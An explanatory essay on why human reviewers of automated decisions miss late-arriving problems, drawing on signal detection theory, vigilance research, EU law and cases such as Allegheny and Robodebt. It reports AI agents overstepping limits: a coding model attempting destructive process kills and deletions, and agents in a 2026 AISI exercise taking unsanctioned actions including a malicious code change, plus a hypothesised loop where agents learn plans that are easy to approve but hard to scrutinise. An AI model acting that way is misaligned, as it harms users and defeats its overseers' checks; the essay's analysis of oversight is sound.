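# Why human reviewers of automated decisions miss serious problems that arrive late

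## What reviewers are asked to catch and how detection is measured

In human review of automated decisions, a person called the reviewer can approve, change or stop a machine's decision before or after it takes effect. Hospitals use human review with diagnostic software, banks with credit scoring, and welfare offices with benefit claims. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Nearly everything a reviewer sees is harmless, and review exists to catch the exceptions.

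Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses an AI model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to approve or refuse these requests during coding sessions. Partway through each session, the study replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts.

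Those figures have limitations. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic ran the study while arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The stakes in real use can be high. In one long session inside Anthropic, the AI model tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. A late-stage threat is a problem like this one, which appears late and decides the outcome.

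### Two senses of "late"

A threat can come late in the reviewer's session, as the dangerous command did for testers who had already answered fifty prompts. The fifty-first command is no harder to read than the first, but by then the reviewer may be tired, bored or in the habit of clicking yes.

A threat can also come late in the life of a case, at the last check before harm, after earlier checks have let it through. At the software company Adobe, AI agents build and verify web pages before an engineer reviews the finished change. An engineer who opens the first change of the morning is fresh, but any remaining fault has survived verification. It is therefore probably less obvious than the faults that verification caught, and the engineer knows that the work has already passed. Gaube and colleagues place human oversight at this late stage when they describe it as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard".

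Both can be true at once, for instance when a reviewer reaches the thirtieth finished change of a long afternoon. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it would not help with a fault that a rested reviewer cannot see either.

### Approving, inspecting and watching

Reviewers do several different jobs. Some approve each action before it happens, some inspect a finished result such as a report or a piece of code, and others watch a process as it runs and step in if something looks wrong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much AI systems should do unsupervised, sets out five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Each role leaves more to the machine than the one before it, and the essay treats the choice among them as a design decision, separate from how capable the machine is.

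Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of the tool's turns of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively watching. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who interrupts often for these reasons may or may not be good at spotting danger.

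The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, regards review during live operation as the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still act before the output takes effect. Where there are too many decisions for that, an organization may have people check a sample afterwards. The EDPS notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone checks.

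How often people object seems to depend heavily on what they review. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of plans, in which the tool sets out a piece of work for approval. Users may scrutinize plans more closely, as Anthropic infers from the gap, but a plan also contains far more to disagree with, and a developer can reject one as a matter of taste. Neither percentage measures how well users were checking, because nobody knows how many of the rejections and approvals were correct.

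### Signal detection theory

Psychologists' standard way to measure detection is signal detection theory. They developed it to study how people perceive faint sights and sounds, and it now covers any task in which someone must tell two kinds of thing apart. *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, uses the example of a radiologist who looks for a tumor in a scan. If there is a tumor, a yes from the doctor is a hit and a no is a miss. If there is none, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

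Two rates summarize the four outcomes. The detection rate, H, is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. The share of real problems missed is therefore 1 − H, and the share of harmless items correctly passed is 1 − F.

The theory then assumes that every item looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Bad items look more suspicious on average, but both kinds vary, so some harmless items look worse than some bad ones. On a graph, the suspicion levels of harmless items form one bell curve, and those of bad items form another, further to the right and partly overlapping the first. The reviewer flags every item above a certain level of suspicion, called the decision criterion.

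Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell bad items from harmless ones at all. To get d′ from the two observed rates, one needs the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

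d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between the peaks.

The formulas for d′ and c can be derived by placing the peak for harmless items at 0, the peak for bad items at d′, and the criterion at k. The share of harmless items above k is F, so z(F) equals −k. The share of bad items above k is H, so z(H) equals d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c, which equals k − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the criterion. c is positive for a reviewer who wants a lot of evidence before flagging anything and negative for one who flags readily.

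### One reviewer, 10,000 decisions

Suppose a reviewer faces 10,000 decisions, including 10 bad ones that earlier checks missed, and that d′ is 2. The table gives the expected results for three criterion positions. The first applies Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example to these decisions.

| Criterion | c | Bad decisions caught, of 10 | Good decisions wrongly flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
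| Flags readily | −0.5 | 9.3 | 3,082 |
| Neutral | 0 | 8.4 | 1,585 |
| False alarms held to 1% | 1.33 | 3.7 | 100 |

With a neutral criterion, the reviewer catches about 84% of the bad decisions but also raises 1,585 false alarms (last column), so only about one flag in 190 is a real problem. Few workplaces would tolerate that for long. If the reviewer holds the false alarm rate to 1%, the follow-up work becomes manageable, with about one real problem in 28 flags, but the detection rate drops to about 37%.

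The reviewer in both rows has the same eyesight and knowledge and is equally able to tell good decisions from bad, but misses fewer than two of the ten bad decisions in one row and more than six in the other. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council on people who monitor for rare events, explains that a miss can result from poor perception or from a conservative criterion. In the 1940s, radiologists were troubled that colleagues read the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that some of them needed more evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

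Moving the criterion can therefore only trade one kind of mistake for the other. To catch 99% of the bad decisions, this reviewer would have to flag about 63% of the good ones. To keep the 84% detection rate with only 1% false alarms, d′ would have to rise from 2 to about 3.3. (Where the criterion ought to sit depends on what each kind of mistake costs and on how rare the problems are.)

Showing reviewers better information can raise d′ without finding sharper reviewers, because they can judge only what is on the screen. Gaube and colleagues list the availability of the right information as the first condition for successful monitoring, ahead of noticing it and interpreting it. For example, a developer who sees only a command may be unable to tell whether it deletes a scratch file or a production database, but might easily tell if the screen also showed the command's target.

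Calculating the numbers also requires knowing which items were bad. A command that destroys data is fairly clearly bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to errors in AI outputs and argues that it can also cover unfair decisions, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

Having few bad items also makes detection harder to measure. With ten bad items, one more catch raises the detection rate by ten percentage points. The neutral reviewer in the example would catch all ten by luck about 18% of the time, and a detection rate of 100% makes z(H) infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bad items, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, and to adjust false alarms the same way. The formula for d′ also assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which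 yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm. If that assumption is wrong, d′ will change when the criterion does, even though the reviewer's ability has stayed the same.

Even so, measuring both detection and false alarms imperfectly is much better than measuring detection alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every problem but is useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements next to the errors.

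### What a falling detection rate leaves open

The Claude Code testers' results are hard to interpret without the missing false-alarm rate. A fall in the detection rate over the course of a monitoring task is called a vigilance decrement, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth first charted in the laboratory in the 1940s. It can have more than one cause. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), an article by psychologists in Santa Barbara, explains that lower sensitivity reduces hits and increases false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion reduces both. If false alarms were already close to zero, they could hardly fall further, and the two causes would look alike.

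Anthropic's article doesn't report a false alarm rate for the testers. Suppose, for illustration, that they wrongly refused 3% of harmless requests early in a session. With a detection rate of 17%, d′ would be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% later, when the detection rate was 5%, d′ would have dropped to about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. But if wrongful refusals had fallen to 0.5%, d′ would still be about 0.9, and only the criterion would have changed.

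Many of the testers may instead not have been reading the requests. A lapse occurs when a reviewer answers without having processed the item. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion reads one request in five and approves the rest unread. The detection rate is then 17% and the false alarm rate 3%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9, even though the reviewer judges the requests they read as well as before. A low d′ can therefore result from inattention as easily as from poor discrimination, although the match with the illustrative figures above proves nothing about the testers. Better training would do little for a reviewer who never reads the requests.

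Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a real problem, which is 0.1% in the example of the 10,000 decisions. Approval fatigue occurs when a reviewer, after many similar requests, drifts into approving them without reading them. Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its risk of failure warrants, as when a reviewer skips most of the checks because the system has been right all month. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence that the person has or could easily get, as when a reviewer sees a log entry that contradicts the system's report and approves the report anyway. The last two overlap, and writers on the subject do not always separate them.

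## Three views of what human review can do

Automation complacency and automation bias both describe a person who could have caught a problem but let it through. People disagree about how far anyone can prevent that. European lawmakers have mostly assumed that a competent reviewer with real authority will catch serious problems. Critics going back to the early 1980s think people cannot do the job of monitoring a machine that is usually right. Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, reject both views as general answers, because the same reviewer can do well or badly depending on how the work is arranged.

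### The reviewer as a dependable last check

An automated system decides from the inputs its designers chose, and some cases do not fit those inputs. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare applicant whose income records conflict with the income they declared. A caseworker can ask the applicant about the conflict, and may know things that were never entered into the system. Review can also help when the reviewer is imperfect. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, even the reviewer who held false alarms to 1% stopped between three and four of the ten bad decisions that every previous check had missed.

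Lawmakers have written this view into two EU regulations. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. It requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

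Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. But the article does not set a minimum detection rate for reviewers or require anyone to measure their rate. It requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but reviewers can be aware of the bias and still have it.

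None of this applies yet, so Article 14 has no track record. The duties for standalone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Providers and deployers of these systems now have until 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

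Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside the prohibition, and it is also a remedy when an exception allows a solely automated decision.

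That gives organizations a reason to put a person at the end of the process in name only. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22. A lender had refused a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the details as trade secrets and pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions.

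That last point did not help SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant has a poor score. The CJEU reasoned that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Treating it as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the bank generally could not give one. The Court did not examine how carefully bank staff read applications or say how much reading would be enough. But a credit agency can no longer assume that its scoring falls outside Article 22 because a bank makes the final decision. Someone who trusts competent reviewers can accept this ruling, since their claim does not cover people who merely sign.

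The EDPS takes four conditions from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) to distinguish real reviewers from nominal ones. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", which means trying to prevent harm. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer meets these conditions. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have done so because the system deserved that much trust or because they had stopped exercising judgment. The EDPS only partly accepts that reviewers can be dependable, and much of the same document discusses mistaken assumptions about human oversight.

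#### The Allegheny call screeners

Some of the best field evidence for this view comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned official records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Some high-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close these without an investigation. The county later discovered that, because of a glitch, the tool had been using wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what workers did with those scores.

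Workers investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the top band.

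The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They had the caller's account and could open the underlying records, which still held the correct information. A worker who gave some weight to the score and some to their own reading of the file would produce the same pattern without suspecting a glitch. The difference hardly matters for the families, but it matters a good deal for late-stage threats, because these workers were judging every case on its merits, as they had before the tool arrived, and were not waiting for a rare failure. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this earlier experience helped, and ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

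Their data end in 2017, and later studies have been less encouraging. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, and found that they were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not.

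People may behave differently when a real child is at risk than when they assess a hypothetical patient. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about laboratory work in general. Even so, the newer results make it hard to treat Allegheny as typical. The county's staff had a second source of information and were in the habit of using it.

#### A harmful code change in 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity exercises in which it had given AI agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to the code of a public software project. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected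 it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

People who believe in human review as a last check have catches like the maintainer's refusal in mind, but the maintainer had help. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that the change was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's own staff learned of it from a security alert on 28 July because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened.

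One refusal is not enough to estimate a detection rate. AISI went back through all the runs, so it did not just pick out a success. But nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the same change, or whether this maintainer would have accepted it without the warning.

### The case that the task is impossible

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the opposing case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run automated plants. A company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer may decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote, in a passage that the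 EDPS quotes.

The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designers could not automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and they include some of the hardest. The central irony is that automating the easy tasks successfully makes the operator's remaining tasks harder, because the better the system works, the less practice the operator has had by the time it fails.

Still, judging whether a result is acceptable is not always "impossible." A developer can see, without following an AI model's reasoning, that a command would delete a production database. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a wrong output looks much like a right one, as it often does at the last check.

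Reviewers who cannot do the job may still take the blame for the result. Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

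Ben Green combined the two complaints in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency that wants to adopt a faulty or contentious algorithm can promise that a person will check every decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can both blame the reviewer. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that its reviewers can do their part, and get public approval before adopting it.

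Australia's Robodebt program, which ran from 2016 to 2019, illustrates Green's concern. It compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. The program had formal human oversight throughout because staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many staff processed them without checking them properly.

Green's evidence shows that reviewers have often failed, but not that they must fail. The Allegheny workers avoided many of the tool's errors, at least when it underestimated the risk. But Green's second complaint holds even if reviewers sometimes do well, because an agency that never tests its reviewers has no basis for reassuring anyone.

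#### Can supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from a premise that defenders of human review would share, that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release cannot replace judgment during use. But the person who has to judge is usually the user, who is also trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and users develop approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, people who hand over the work also lose some of the skill needed to check it.

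They then describe a feedback loop. Companies commonly use human feedback to train AI models and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer is more likely than an alert one to approve a confident, smoothly written plan that omits an important detail. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, the agent can learn to produce more plans that are easy to approve and hard to examine. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the developer measures approval but wants careful scrutiny.

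Such training would lower even a fresh and skilled reviewer's d′, because bad outputs would come to look more like good ones.

The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Their evidence that reviewers get worse comes from people's own accounts, from studies of overreliance and lost skills in several fields, and from an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They report no measurement of how well people catch dangerous actions after supervising agents for a month or a year.

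Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's usage data showed that experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from beginners, although nobody knows whether they catch more problems.

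Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that reading them takes attention the reviewer no longer has, and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The antidepressant experiment supports their argument.

The third objection is that AI systems will need less watching as they become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that developers who pursue alignment by training on human preferences depend on the same tired judges.

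Still, they want people to keep reviewing. They want developers to redesign the tools and employers to redesign the job, which would make little sense if the task were strictly impossible.

### Reliability as a property of the arrangement

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override made this difficult, and managers in some offices discouraged or forbade it. The Allegheny call workers could also depart from their tool's recommendation, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. But they had the records open and years of practice at deciding without a score. A regulator who asked only whether a person could overrule the algorithm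 would have seen little difference between the two groups.

Many human-factors researchers would expect a contrast like this. They think reliability depends on the task, the time available, the information on the screen and the incentives, so asking how good people are at oversight in general makes little sense to them. The EDPS similarly says that there is no "one-size-fits-all model".

Even within one job, some tasks take longer than others. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, as the EDPS points out, whereas judging whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that software developers who supervise agents do several kinds of oversight work, each with its own trade-offs, and rely on rules of thumb. Mitchell and colleagues give two examples from research on experienced developers, who may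 assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts save a great deal of effort but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

Time is the easiest of these factors to put into numbers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes V for the number of items that need review in a given period, L for the time it takes to review one properly, and C for the total reviewer time available. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

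V × L ≤ C

Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and each case needs five. Sixty cases take 300 minutes, which leaves an hour to spare. If the caseload doubles to 120, the reviewer needs 600 minutes and must either leave 48 cases unread or spend only three minutes on each case. Greater competence or legal authority doesn't change this arithmetic, although better tools might reduce the time each case needs.

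An organization may not notice when this happens. If a share p of V items contain an error and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose that 1% of 1,000 monthly decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they find eight and miss two. If the volume doubles and the rushed reviewers catch only 40%, they still find eight, and a manager who counts the errors found would see no change, but they now miss twelve.

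There is some evidence that time pressure has this kind of effect. Naito reports from earlier research that promotion at the patent office reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less knowledgeable, so the lost time is a more likely cause.

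Naito also works out how long an organization can keep up if its workload grows at a compound rate g per year while its capacity stays the same. The workload reaches the limit after

t = ln(C / VL) / ln(1 + g)

years, where V and L are the starting values. The reviewer with an hour to spare would run out of time in about eight months if the workload grew by 30% a year. Doubling the staff would postpone that by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and nobody has calibrated it against a real institution. It is also meant only for settings where outsiders can submit as much as they like and no mechanical test can establish whether the work is correct, such as patent applications or court filings. A hospital with a steady caseload might keep up indefinitely. That limitation fits the human-factors view, on which whether review works is a question about a particular workplace.

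Reviewers with plenty of time can still fail because of their incentives. Robodebt's managers set targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and in the experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Such reviewers may see the problem and approve it anyway. In that case, their ability to detect problems (d′) is intact, but their employer has given them a stricter decision criterion by discouraging flagging.

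The weakness of the human-factors view is that it can explain any result, because a catch can always be credited to a good arrangement and a miss blamed on a bad one. Bainbridge's claim is easier to challenge. To be useful, the human-factors view has to predict which change will help, for example that giving reviewers the raw records will raise their detection rate, and someone then has to test the prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask for controlled studies of this kind, because they could not tell from the glitch in Allegheny which feature of the office had made the difference. The view is also hard for lawmakers to apply, because they have to write rules that cover hospitals, banks and police forces at once, and the right arrangement may differ among them.

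### Where the views part

People in this debate disagree about what happens when a capable person with enough information and authority reviews automated decisions. Nobody defends using a reviewer who lacks either, and few people want to abolish human review. The table gives each view in its simplest form, and most people who hold it would add qualifications.

| Disputed point | A dependable last check | An impossible task | A product of the arrangement |
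|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Trained, motivated reviewers can stay alert | Attention fades, and effort will not prevent it | Detection falls in some tasks and not in others |
| Rare problems and reliable machines | Reviewers who know a system's limits can allow for them | The more reliable the machine, the worse the check | The effect depends on what reviewers see and what a false alarm costs them |
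| Expertise when time is short | Competence protects | Even experts cannot follow a machine that is too fast for them | Expertise helps if there is time and information to use it |
| Repeated chances to notice | A second reviewer adds protection | People relax because someone else is checking | Checks add up if they fail for different reasons |
| Redesign | Training, authority and a way to intervene are mostly enough | The institution, not the reviewer, should carry the burden | Large gains are possible, but each change needs a test |

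Some existing evidence fits one view better than another. For example, Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts seems to count against the idea that people stay alert over a long session. But a defender of human review could fairly object that the testers lacked fitting intentions because they had nothing of their own at stake. A fair test would use competent people who care about the result.

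Part of the dispute would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose a reviewer reliably catches 60% of the bad decisions that reach the last check. A hospital might consider that well worth paying for. Green could accept the figure and still object if the hospital had told patients that a doctor's review made the system safe, or if it blamed the doctor for missing the other 40%.

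## Does detection fall as a review session goes on?

Radar crews hunting German submarines in the Second World War missed some that appeared on their screens, even though they had every reason to stay alert. Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He examined the crews' working conditions and then built an equally monotonous laboratory task.

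### Mackworth's clock test

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test. A person watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle against a plain white surface, like the hand of a clock, taking one equal step every second. The person had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

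People on the two-hour watch did best in the first half-hour. Detection then dropped sharply and stayed low for the remaining three half-hours. People who took a break after the first half-hour recovered completely. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research written by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces results from three other laboratories, with about 30 signals an hour and watches of up to two hours. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

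Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, people watched the clock while listening for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rate jumped after an hour, when they received a single message urging them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told people beforehand to be on high alert and expect more signals while it was there, but the warning had no effect.

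Most organizations prepare their reviewers with a similar warning. A training course can tell people that the fiftieth case matters as much as the first, and Article 14 of the AI Act calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, but neither breaks up a long afternoon of reviewing. Shalev concludes from the clock test that maintaining performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity". That seems too strong, because a half-hour break could remove the decline and a telephone call could at least interrupt it.

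The decline can also start much sooner than half an hour. *Beyond detection rate* describes a task in which people watch a stream of images that each stay on screen for 0.8 seconds, and report the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection falls within about three minutes. Averaged over many people, detection usually drops steeply at first and then more slowly. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, individuals rarely follow this average curve closely, so a rule that every reviewer must stop after 30 minutes would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

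### Three causes of the same decline

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of problems in the first hour and 65% in the second. The table shows how the other measurements would change if the drop came only from a stricter criterion, only from lower sensitivity, or only from more lapses. In the last row, the reviewer approves 19% of items without reading them and judges the rest as well as before.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
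|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Second hour, stricter criterion | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Second hour, lower sensitivity | 65% | 12% | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Second hour, more lapses | 65% | 4% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

When a reviewer mainly becomes more reluctant to object, the criterion (c) rises but sensitivity (d′) barely changes. Lapses in attention lower d′ and raise c, so an analyst who used only the standard formulas would conclude that the reviewer had become less perceptive and more cautious, even though neither had happened.

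Researchers have debated these causes since the early 1960s, as *The vigilance decrement* describes. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent suggested at a symposium in 1961 that people on watch raise their criterion. In 1963 he and Margaret Gregory published experiments that supported this, although detection did not fall in them. That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear drop in d′ among people watching for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had compared dozens of studies and found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline. Sensitivity fell in only some of the experiments, typically by about 20%.

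In an experiment published in 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested which kinds of task make people less sensitive to signals over time. People listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that had to use memory at the faster pace. A developer who judges a command against a memory of what is normal for the project is doing something like the memory task. But few people review anywhere near 30 commands a minute, so on Parasuraman's account most of them should keep their sensitivity.

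See and colleagues challenged that account in 1995, when they pooled 42 later studies and found losses of sensitivity in many more kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many of the losses in modern experiments might be artificial, because false alarms were already too close to zero to fall. They asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were much easier to mistake for targets than the names of everyday objects. When the researchers compared only the two kinds of animal, people's criterion for responding had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. When they included the everyday objects, sensitivity appeared to fall as well.

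Critics objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored a lot of older work, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees. The problem that Thomson and colleagues identified is not a reason to dismiss the older experiments with plenty of false alarms. But false alarms are rare in most review jobs, so the problem would affect almost any attempt to measure a reviewer's sensitivity at work.

### Measuring lapses separately

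Hits and false alarms provide only two numbers, which is too few to estimate sensitivity, the criterion and lapses separately. One solution is to vary how obvious the signals are and plot the share of yes answers against signal strength. This usually gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve.

Each cause changes the curve differently. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve to the right, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its upper end, because someone who is not paying attention can miss even the most obvious signal. So if a reviewer misses 10% of the commands that anyone would recognize as dangerous, the cause is probably lapses rather than low sensitivity or a strict criterion.

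McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves from the first and last parts of a visual monitoring task in 99 young adults. They found evidence that over time people used a stricter criterion, became less sensitive and lapsed more often.

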